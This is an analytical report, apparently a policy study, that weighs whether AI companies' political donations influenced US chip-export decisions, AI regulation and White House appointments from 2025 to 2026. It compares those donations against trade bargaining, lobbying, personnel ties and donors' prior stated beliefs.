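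Trump also refused Nvidia's larger request soon after the gift. On 31 October, Huang said he hoped to sell Blackwell chips in China but that the decision was up to Trump. Two days later, Trump said in a television interview that the most advanced chips would be reserved for the United States. In December he approved sales of the H200 but not Blackwell. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) highlights Huang's testimony that selling Blackwell chips to China would be good for America, so Huang had not abandoned that goal.

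Trump's earlier position is evidence against the claim that the $25 million made him willing to sell advanced chips to China. The gift could still have made him approve the H200 sooner or on better terms, but the only evidence for that is the two-month gap between the gift and the approval.

The revenue negotiation also gives little sign that Trump was repaying the gift with better terms. Huang testified that Trump first demanded 50% of the proceeds from H200 sales, more than three times the 15% agreed for the H20. Huang offered 15%, and they settled on 25%.

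However, so much money was at stake that even a small effect on the terms would have repaid Nvidia for its gift. If Nvidia sold $10 billion of H200 chips to China (an invented figure), each percentage point of the government's share would be worth $100 million, so the gift would pay for itself if it lowered the share by a quarter of a point. Comparing opening offers could not detect such a small difference.

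### Who persuaded Trump on the H200

Huang had unusually good access to the administration. He told House investigators that his two main contacts there were Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (Mollman, 2026). *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him* (Occhino, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that his efforts to persuade Trump on the H200 had frustrated national security officials.

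Nvidia also helped write the conditions for the sales. Tim Teter, its general counsel, testified on 2 December 2026 that a senior Commerce Department official had asked him to help work out the terms. He sent a draft to prospective Chinese buyers and put their edits into a proposal for Washington, according to *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026). *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* (Gooding, 2026) reports that the chairmen of the two House committees, in their joint statement on the interview, named Alibaba as one of the companies Nvidia had helped.

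This is direct evidence that Nvidia helped shape the policy's details. But Commerce had good reasons to consult Nvidia whether or not the company had donated, because only Nvidia could say what it could deliver and which conditions its customers would accept.

The most useful evidence about the gift may be gone. Huang said he could not recall whether he had deleted text messages with Trump and Lutnick. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary, he routinely deletes his messages and answered "I do not recall" 138 times. The lack of a message linking the gift to the H200 is therefore weak evidence that there was no link. The White House, Lutnick, O'Rourke and the charity that collected the ballroom money may still have copies or records.

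### Trade, revenue and dependence on American chips

Trade bargaining with China explains more of the decisions than Nvidia's gifts do. The April 2025 restriction came while the two countries were rapidly imposing tariffs on each other. The July reversal followed talks in which China agreed to resume exports of rare-earth magnets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a negotiating chip, and Lutnick said resuming its sale was part of the magnet deal. The H200 approval came less than six weeks after Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed on a trade truce in Busan, South Korea.

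The government's share of revenue gave Trump another reason to approve sales. On the same hypothetical $10 billion in H200 sales, a 25% share would bring in $2.5 billion, or 100 times the ballroom gift. But that revenue goes to the Treasury, while the ballroom is a project Trump cares about personally, so the larger sum did not necessarily matter more to him.

Nvidia's main public argument is that sales keep other countries dependent on American technology. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. A laboratory that writes its programs for Nvidia's software can't easily switch to another company's chips. Lutnick put this more bluntly in July 2025, saying the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology.

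Critics reply that China is building its own chips anyway, and that sales meanwhile give its companies and military computing power they would otherwise lack. Officials may sincerely accept Nvidia's argument, but Huang made it to them more often than anyone else, so we can't tell from its popularity in the administration whether they came to it independently.

| Decision | Nvidia's gifts | Trade bargaining | Revenue share | Dependence on American chips |
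|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 restriction, April 2025 | Does not fit | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| H20 reversal, summer 2025 | Weak fit: no new gift | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Refusal of Blackwell, November 2025 | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit | Partial fit |
| H200 approval, December 2025 | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Data-centre rule, November 2026 | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit |

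The gifts are a good explanation for only one of the five decisions, and every rival explanation fits that decision too. Concern for national security would explain the three decisions that went against Nvidia. These explanations don't rule out a small role for the ballroom gift in the December 2025 decision, but they can account for it without the gift.

### The 2026 rules and Huang's return

BIS turned Trump's H200 announcement into formal conditions in January 2026, so some accounts date the approval to that month. Because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, the government collected its 25% of the sales to China as a tariff on chips entering the United States. Nvidia had to route the chips from Taiwan through the United States for outside testing. Some H200s reached China, and Teter testified that he knew of no checks Nvidia had made inside the country on where they ended up.

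The next major change went against Nvidia. On 16 November 2026, BIS issued an interim rule to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in other countries' data centres. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) reports that BIS wanted to stop customers from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule covers third-party data centres in countries under US arms embargoes and adds licence requirements for five more countries. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), names them as Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil.

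Singapore matters because Nvidia's accounts long made it hard to tell where its chips went. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia billed customers there for $23.7 billion, or 18% of its revenue, but shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of revenue.

Huang had resigned four days before BIS issued the rule, after reports of affairs, including one with a former executive of Megaspeed. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, has faced investigation over allegations that it diverted Nvidia's chips to China, which it denies. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. But the *Journal* describes the rule as long awaited, so the scandal probably explains the rule's timing better than BIS's reasons for writing it.

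The rule is evidence against the claim that Nvidia's $26 million bought lasting protection. It came when Nvidia's gifts were unchanged but Huang was no longer in charge, as we would expect if his access to Trump mattered more than the company's money. But the scandal had also greatly increased pressure on the administration, so we can't separate the effect of the leadership change from that of the scandal using this episode alone.

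Trump told CNBC on 23 November that he had convinced Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang. Nvidia's shares rose more than 30% that day, adding nearly $1 trillion to its value. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer linked the ballroom gift to Trump's handling of the affair. In an interview reproduced in *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026), Trump said he acted because the country must protect its geniuses, and added that Xi had just called Huang the most brilliant person in the business. Nvidia's importance to the economy gave Trump a strong reason to act even without a gift, so Schumer's claim rates as "timing only".

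By early December, the rules stood as follows:

| Product or sale | Rule |
|---|---|
| Blackwell chips to China | Not allowed |
| H200 chips to China | Allowed for approved customers, with a licence, outside testing and a 25% payment |
| H20 chips to China | Licences available in return for 15% of revenue |
| Chips for overseas data centres serving Chinese companies | Licence required under the November 2026 rule |

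Accounts differ on when the November rule begins to apply. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives 19 November, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) says it takes effect after 90 days, in mid-February 2027. Both could be right if the rule has separate effective and compliance dates. If BIS weakens the rule now that Huang is back, his access will look more important, but if BIS leaves it unchanged, the evidence against Nvidia's influence will be stronger.

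### Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon on the other side

AI donors disagree more sharply about chip exports than almost anything else. Anthropic, which buys computing power and competes with Chinese developers, wants strict controls. In March 2025 it urged the White House to restrict the H20, and in April it asked the Commerce Department to keep and strengthen the diffusion rule. It also warned of smuggling, which Nvidia dismissed as "tall tales". In December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that he regretfully believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips.

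Nvidia gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, and Anthropic gave $50,000. Yet the government restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip within weeks of Anthropic's request. A month later, it repealed the diffusion rule, which Nvidia opposed and Anthropic wanted to keep.

The GAIN AI Act set Nvidia against some of its largest customers. The bill, sponsored by the Indiana Republican Jim Banks, would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon supported it, while Nvidia and the White House opposed it. The Senate included it in its version of the 2025 defence bill, but the House did not, and negotiators left it out of the final text.

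Microsoft and Amazon, which opposed Nvidia over the GAIN AI Act, had given or pledged almost $17 million in cash to Trump's inauguration and ballroom, compared with Nvidia's $26 million. The side with the larger total won, but the only link between that money and Congress's decision is Trump's opposition to the bill, and the bill conflicted with his plan to sell more chips to China. This report rates the claim that Nvidia's gifts killed the act as "timing only".

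Anthropic's gifts have since grown much larger, but they went to Public First Action, not to Trump's projects. When the company gave the first $20 million in early 2026, it named export controls among the policies it hoped to support. The only major tightening since then, the November rule, followed both of Anthropic's $20 million gifts, but the scandal at Nvidia explains the rule's timing much better.

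### Chip controls in Congress

Congress has generally favoured stricter controls than Trump has. In January 2026, the House voted 369–22 to let the Commerce Department control remote access to restricted chips. Later that month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China much as it can block arms sales. Neither bill had become law by early December.

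Because these votes were so lopsided, contributions can explain little about them. Members of both parties wanted to keep advanced technology from China long before AI companies started giving large sums. Nvidia's largest known gifts also went to Trump's projects, and those gifts do not directly affect how a House member votes. A study of Nvidia's influence in Congress would have to look instead at the bills that committee chairs and party leaders held back.

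The Senate's amendment to the 2026 defence bill contains chip controls, but the House bill does not, so negotiators must decide whether to keep them. In 2025, the provision that only the Senate had adopted was dropped at this stage. This time, the Republican chairmen of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the select committee on China called on Congress on 4 December to pass export control legislation before the end of the year.

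The Senate Banking Committee heard a similar demand from both parties on 3 December. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, called on Congress to stop advanced chips from reaching China, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of putting profits ahead of national security.

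If negotiators drop the controls again, drafts and correspondence could show whether the White House, Nvidia or House leaders asked them to. If they keep the controls, Trump will have to decide whether to sign a defence bill that limits his power to make deals over chips. Either result would be more informative than the H200 approval, because Trump and many in his party now openly disagree.

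## Weighing lobbying, appointments and shared beliefs

Most of the large AI donors also pay lobbyists, and several have former colleagues in the White House. Some gave to politicians who had agreed with them for years. Lobbying, appointments or shared beliefs could each produce a favourable decision without a contribution, so anyone who attributes such a decision to contributions has to rule out these other causes or show how they worked together with the money.

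### Lobbying budgets and political gifts

The table sets companies' federal lobbying reports beside the main political gifts that they and their leaders have made since December 2024.

| Company | Lobbying in 2024 | Lobbying in 2025 | Lobbying in 2026 | Main political gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | About $13.8 million, first half only | $26.3 million | $19.0 million to September | $71 million |
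| OpenAI | About $1.8 million | Nearly $3 million | $2.2 million to June | $56 million, nearly all from the Brockmans |
| Anthropic | About $0.7 million | $3.1 million | $3.5 million to June | $43 million |
| Nvidia | $0.64 million | $4.9 million | $1.25 million, April to June only | $26 million |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $1.8 million | $2.7 million to September | Not in the main press tallies | $62 million, leaving out cryptocurrency groups |

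The 2024 figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are calculated from the 2025 totals and growth rates in Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. Nvidia's annual totals come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and the 2024 figure for Andreessen Horowitz comes from The American Bazaar. For Meta's half-year figure, subtracting the third quarter from Claypool's total for the first three quarters of 2025 gives $14.0 million. Issue One (2025), a group that campaigns against money in politics, puts this 1.5% above the same period of 2024.

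The table's 2026 figures come from two Axios articles, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and two other sources. Nvidia's figure is from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), and Meta's $5.9 million for the third quarter is from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

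The latest lobbying total for the other AI companies may be too high. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts third-quarter lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million combined, 23% more than in the second quarter. That implies $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the companies' own totals add up to $4.4 million. The higher figures may combine the companies' reports with those of the outside lobbying firms they hired, which would count the same fees twice. If so, the growth rate is more reliable than the total.

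OpenAI's leaders and a company Altman co-founded have given about eight times what OpenAI reported spending on lobbying, and Anthropic and its employees have given about six times what Anthropic reported. In Akey's study of special elections, companies spent $19 on lobbying for every dollar they gave to a sitting member of Congress. The comparison is loose because the law caps those contributions, but it shows how unusual the AI donors are. Meta is closer to the older pattern, with political gifts since the start of 2025 totaling about 1.6 times its federal lobbying spending.

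Published totals for Andreessen Horowitz are much higher than $62 million. Latin Times, citing the *New York Times*, put federal giving by the firm and its founders at more than $115 million by May 2026. Americans for Financial Reform, an advocacy group, counted $74 million to the major crypto and AI committees up to March. Subtracting the $50 million for Leading the Future leaves about $24 million for crypto groups, which has little to do with AI.

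### What lobbying can explain

A lobbying report lists topics but not which side the company took or how much it spent on each. Still, the reports show that companies lobbied on some bills when their political gifts had hardly begun. Axios (2025) reports that Anthropic lobbied on the AI provisions of Trump's budget bill in the second quarter of 2025, when its only known gift to Trump's side was $50,000. *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (Axios, 2025) reports that Andreessen Horowitz lobbied on the annual defence bill in the third quarter. In November, House leaders tried to add a ban on enforcing state AI laws to that bill. Both efforts to block state laws failed, so neither companies' lobbying nor their gifts were enough to get them passed.

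Opponents of the AI companies also lobbied. Bloomberg Government found that the Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025 and that a songwriters' group paid more than Anthropic did. This spending makes the music industry's lobbying a more plausible explanation for Marsha Blackburn's break with the moratorium.

Nvidia's lobbying spending does not closely match its policy wins. The company spent $620,000 between April and June 2025, its lowest quarterly total that year. Two weeks after that quarter ended, the government agreed to license the H20. Nvidia then tripled its quarterly spending to $1.9 million, and spent about $1.4 million in the quarter when Trump approved the H200. Jensen Huang's conversations with Trump explain these decisions better than the size of the budget does. Lobbying reports are a poor guide to those conversations, because an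 employee who spends less than a fifth of his working time on lobbying does not have to register as a lobbyist.

Anthropic spent $1.97 million on lobbying in the spring quarter of 2026, its highest quarterly total yet, and its lobbyists met officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. In June, Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, and the company had to take them offline. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Around the same time, the government delayed OpenAI's latest model, even though people and companies linked to OpenAI had given $31 million to Trump's committees. The delays are evidence against the idea that those gifts bought general protection, although they were milder than the controls on Anthropic.

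Anthropic's gifts alone contradict the claim Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, made to Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The company has also outspent OpenAI on lobbying. Lobbying budgets, like gifts, therefore have to be matched to what a company asked for before anyone can say whether it succeeded.

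Research on AI lobbying concentrates on how companies try to persuade officials. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry might capture American regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (shaping which problems officials consider), thirteen mentioned advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academics. The study records what these experts believed and did not compare decisions that companies had lobbied on with decisions they had not. It therefore identifies routes of influence to look for but cannot show how often any of them changed a policy.

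It is easier to set the agenda when officials know little about the subject. Sludge (2026), a news site that covers money in politics, reports that one in four lobbyists now works on AI. It cites academics who told the Associated Press that AI lobbyists gain an edge over impartial policy groups by presenting their meetings as education for congressional offices. A company that can explain a new model can be useful to an official even if it hasn't given any money.

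### From the industry to the White House

David Sacks held the White House's main AI post from Trump's return to office until March 2026. The Campaign Legal Center records that he and his wife gave $800,000 to Trump's joint fundraising committee between May and September 2024, in addition to the money raised at his June fundraiser. Trump announced the appointment in December 2024. Sacks worked as a special government employee, a part-time status limited to 130 days a year, and had waivers that let him keep some of his AI and crypto investments. He helped negotiate the Emirati chip deal and pressed for the executive order against state AI laws.

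Sacks's money could have helped him get the AI post, but he had also endorsed Trump publicly and knew the industry. Larry Ellison gave $45 million in 2024, more than 50 times what the Sackses gave directly, and received no comparable office. That suggests the size of a donor's own gifts did not determine who got the post, though Ellison may not have wanted it. This report rates the claim that giving secured the appointment as "timing only".

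Howard Lutnick, a financier, gave more than $11 million to groups supporting Trump before he became commerce secretary. Elon Musk gave far more and ran the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office. According to the Campaign Legal Center, White House staff told federal purchasing officials to contract with Musk's company xAI. Both men had personal ties to Trump by then, so the effects of their gifts are hard to separate from those of friendship and shared aims.

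The clearest evidence that Trump considers donations when he fills posts is his handling of the nomination to lead NASA. In May 2025 he withdrew the nomination of Jared Isaacman, a billionaire ally of Musk, and said he did so after learning that Isaacman had given to Democrats and never to a Republican. Isaacman later gave MAGA Inc. $1 million, and Trump nominated him again in November. Trump's explanation is direct evidence that Isaacman's past giving counted against him. The evidence that the later gift led to the second nomination is weaker, because Trump fell out with Musk around the time of the withdrawal and reconciled with him before nominating Isaacman again.

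Other appointments look more like the result of careers and networks. Sriram Krishnan had been a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz for four years before he became a senior White House adviser on AI, a post he held until June 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser and one of the officials behind the AI Action Plan, came from the AI company Scale AI. But he had already been the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term, years before AI companies gave large sums, and that experience is enough to explain his return without donations.

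In March 2026 Trump also named Huang, Ellison, Marc Andreessen, Mark Zuckerberg and the Google co-founder Sergey Brin to his science council. Issue One argues that such access brought protection, because the White House intervened to spare Zuckerberg and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, from testifying at a Senate hearing in July. But Issue One does not list Pichai among the executives who serve as advisers, so a council seat is a poor explanation for why he was spared. Meta and Google had also donated to the inauguration and the ballroom. The Senate had no plans to question executives from the other donor companies, so there is no comparison that could show whether donating helped.

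People also move from government to AI companies. OpenAI hired a former Trump adviser to lead its energy policy, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Anthropic hired Tarun Chhabra, who had handled technology policy on Joe Biden's National Security Council, and Elizabeth Kelly, who had led the government's AI Safety Institute. These hires give a company knowledge of how officials think, but they don't appear in campaign finance reports or lists of gifts. Anthropic's hires may also have made Sacks more suspicious of the company, so an employee's ties to one administration can hurt a company under the next.

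### What Andreessen Horowitz told the White House

The best evidence of an AI donor shaping a White House decision concerns lobbying. *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026) describes the firm as a key adviser on AI to White House officials and Republican congressional aides. According to the Revolving Door Project's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the firm helped influence the contents of the December 2025 order against state AI laws. A former White House official told Bloomberg that the firm's chief lobbyist, Collin McCune, had veto power over any AI proposal.

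If accurate, this is direct evidence that the firm influenced the order's contents. It does not show that the founders' $6 million gift to MAGA Inc. in early 2025 bought that influence. Officials might have consulted the firm because Krishnan had worked there or because they agreed with it. "Veto power" is one unnamed person's description, and it is hard to reconcile with the June 2026 order, which still called for companies to submit new models for a voluntary review. Researchers could check the claim by comparing the firm's suggestions with successive drafts and with suggestions that officials rejected.

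### What they believed before the money

Several donors and officials had made their views on AI public long before the gifts in question.

| Person | Earlier position | Date | Later gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Signed an order to promote American leadership in AI and reduce barriers to its use | February 2019 | Received AI donors' money from 2024 |
| Sam Altman | Asked the Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models | May 2023 | $1 million to the inauguration |
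| Jensen Huang | Told the *Financial Times* that chip controls could do enormous damage to American technology companies | May 2023 | Nvidia's $26 million to Trump's projects |
| Marc Andreessen | Wrote that the greatest risk of AI was China winning, and that companies should build as fast as they could | June 2023 | Half of $50 million to Leading the Future |
| Dario Amodei | Asked the Senate for mandatory testing and a secure chip supply chain | July 2023 | Anthropic's $40 million to Public First Action |
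| Ted Cruz | Argued in the *Wall Street Journal* against Biden's approach to AI regulation | March 2024 | Received $3,300 from Altman |

Shared belief is a strong explanation for Trump's deregulation of AI, given his 2019 order and his 2023 promise to repeal Biden's order. Cruz had likewise taken his position seven months before Altman's cheque. Andreessen and Amodei backed groups that promoted what they had already argued for in public, so their gifts look like attempts to advance settled views. Those views may still reflect self-interest. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) quotes the former diplomat James Andrew Lewis, who argues that regulation benefits a company when "it hinders your competitors". Andreessen also has a financial interest, because he invests in start-ups that would have to pay for compliance.

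Altman fits this explanation less well. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous, though two years earlier he had seemed to favor such a requirement. In the meantime, his company had grown, its competitors had caught up and the party in power had changed. A donor's position can shift towards an official's, and their agreement is then no sign that the official gave way.

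Trump became open to selling China a weakened Blackwell chip before Nvidia's ballroom gift but after its inaugural gift and several meetings with Huang. The chip sales look like a change of mind if one considers only the Chinese company Huawei, which his first administration cut off from much American technology. But in 2018 he also rescued ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company, from a ban on buying American parts, as a favour to Xi Jinping during trade talks. The ZTE case shows that he was willing to bargain with export controls long before Nvidia gave him anything, and it supports trade as the explanation for the H20 and H200 decisions.

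### Europe delayed its rules without super PACs

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the member states agree, so this comparison uses the Commission's decision to seek a delay.

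AI companies have no European equivalent of Leading the Future, and European commissioners do not run for election. Yet the Commission moved toward what the industry wanted. As recently as July 2025, it had ruled out a pause after the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, requested a two-year pause. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were running late, and European leaders feared falling behind the United States and China. Lobbying, practical problems and worries about competitiveness can evidently lead officials to soften AI rules when nobody is threatening to spend money against them.

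This weakens any argument that treats softer AI rules in America as evidence of campaign money's influence. Campaign money may still have had an effect there, since the same result can have different causes in different places. The decisions also differed in that the Commission wanted to postpone rules but keep them in law, while the House voted to ban state rules for ten years.

Corporate money also enters European politics. Some member states, including Germany, let companies donate to national parties, and technology companies lobby heavily in Brussels. American policy also puts pressure on Europe. Consumer Federation of America's *Quid Bro Quo* (2025) says the Trump administration urged technology companies not to comply with European consumer protection law, and counts this among the administration's favours to the industry. If gifts to Trump encouraged that pressure, American political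 money may have affected European rules without funding European campaigns. A cleaner comparison would examine whether a country with little exposure to American pressure and no large AI donors softened its rules over the same period.

### When a gift opens the door for a lobbyist

Six large technology companies, including Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, employed 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, according to Issue One. That is about three for every five members of Congress, and officials cannot meet with everyone. Michael Beckel of Issue One told Fortune (2026) that companies want "friends in Washington who will listen to their perspectives". A campaign contribution could help a lobbyist get a meeting, and then both the money and the lobbyist's argument would have influenced the result.

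In an invented example, a lobbyist who meets the right official has a 30% chance of getting a rule changed, and one who does not has a 10% chance. Companies that give nothing get the meeting 20% of the time, and donors get it 60% of the time. The chances of success are then:

Without a gift: (0.20 × 0.30) + (0.80 × 0.10) = 0.14

With a gift: (0.60 × 0.30) + (0.40 × 0.10) = 0.22

The gift accounts for eight of every 22 of donors' successes. In each of those eight, the record would show a meeting, a good argument and an official who could honestly say the argument changed his mind.

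The experiment with congressional offices supports only the first step of this example, getting the meeting. To test every step in a real case, a researcher would need to know who arranged the meeting, whether similar companies that gave nothing asked for one, and what the official thought beforehand.

Fundraising can also influence policy through an appointment. If Sacks's June 2024 fundraiser helped him get his post, the money it raised had some part in every decision he later influenced, even though no donor paid for any of them. The fundraiser may not have helped, because Trump might have appointed him anyway.

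Changes in personnel help roughly to separate these routes. Andreessen and Horowitz gave MAGA Inc. another $6 million in March 2026, the month Sacks left his White House post. Two months later, Trump was about to sign the order with the 90-day review of new models. If gifts alone had protected the industry, the order should not have got that far. Sacks's objection then got the review shortened, which suggests that a trusted adviser could still win a concession that the donations had not secured. But public alarm about powerful models was also growing that spring. White House drafts from before and after Sacks's departure would show whether officials had planned a review while he was still in the post.
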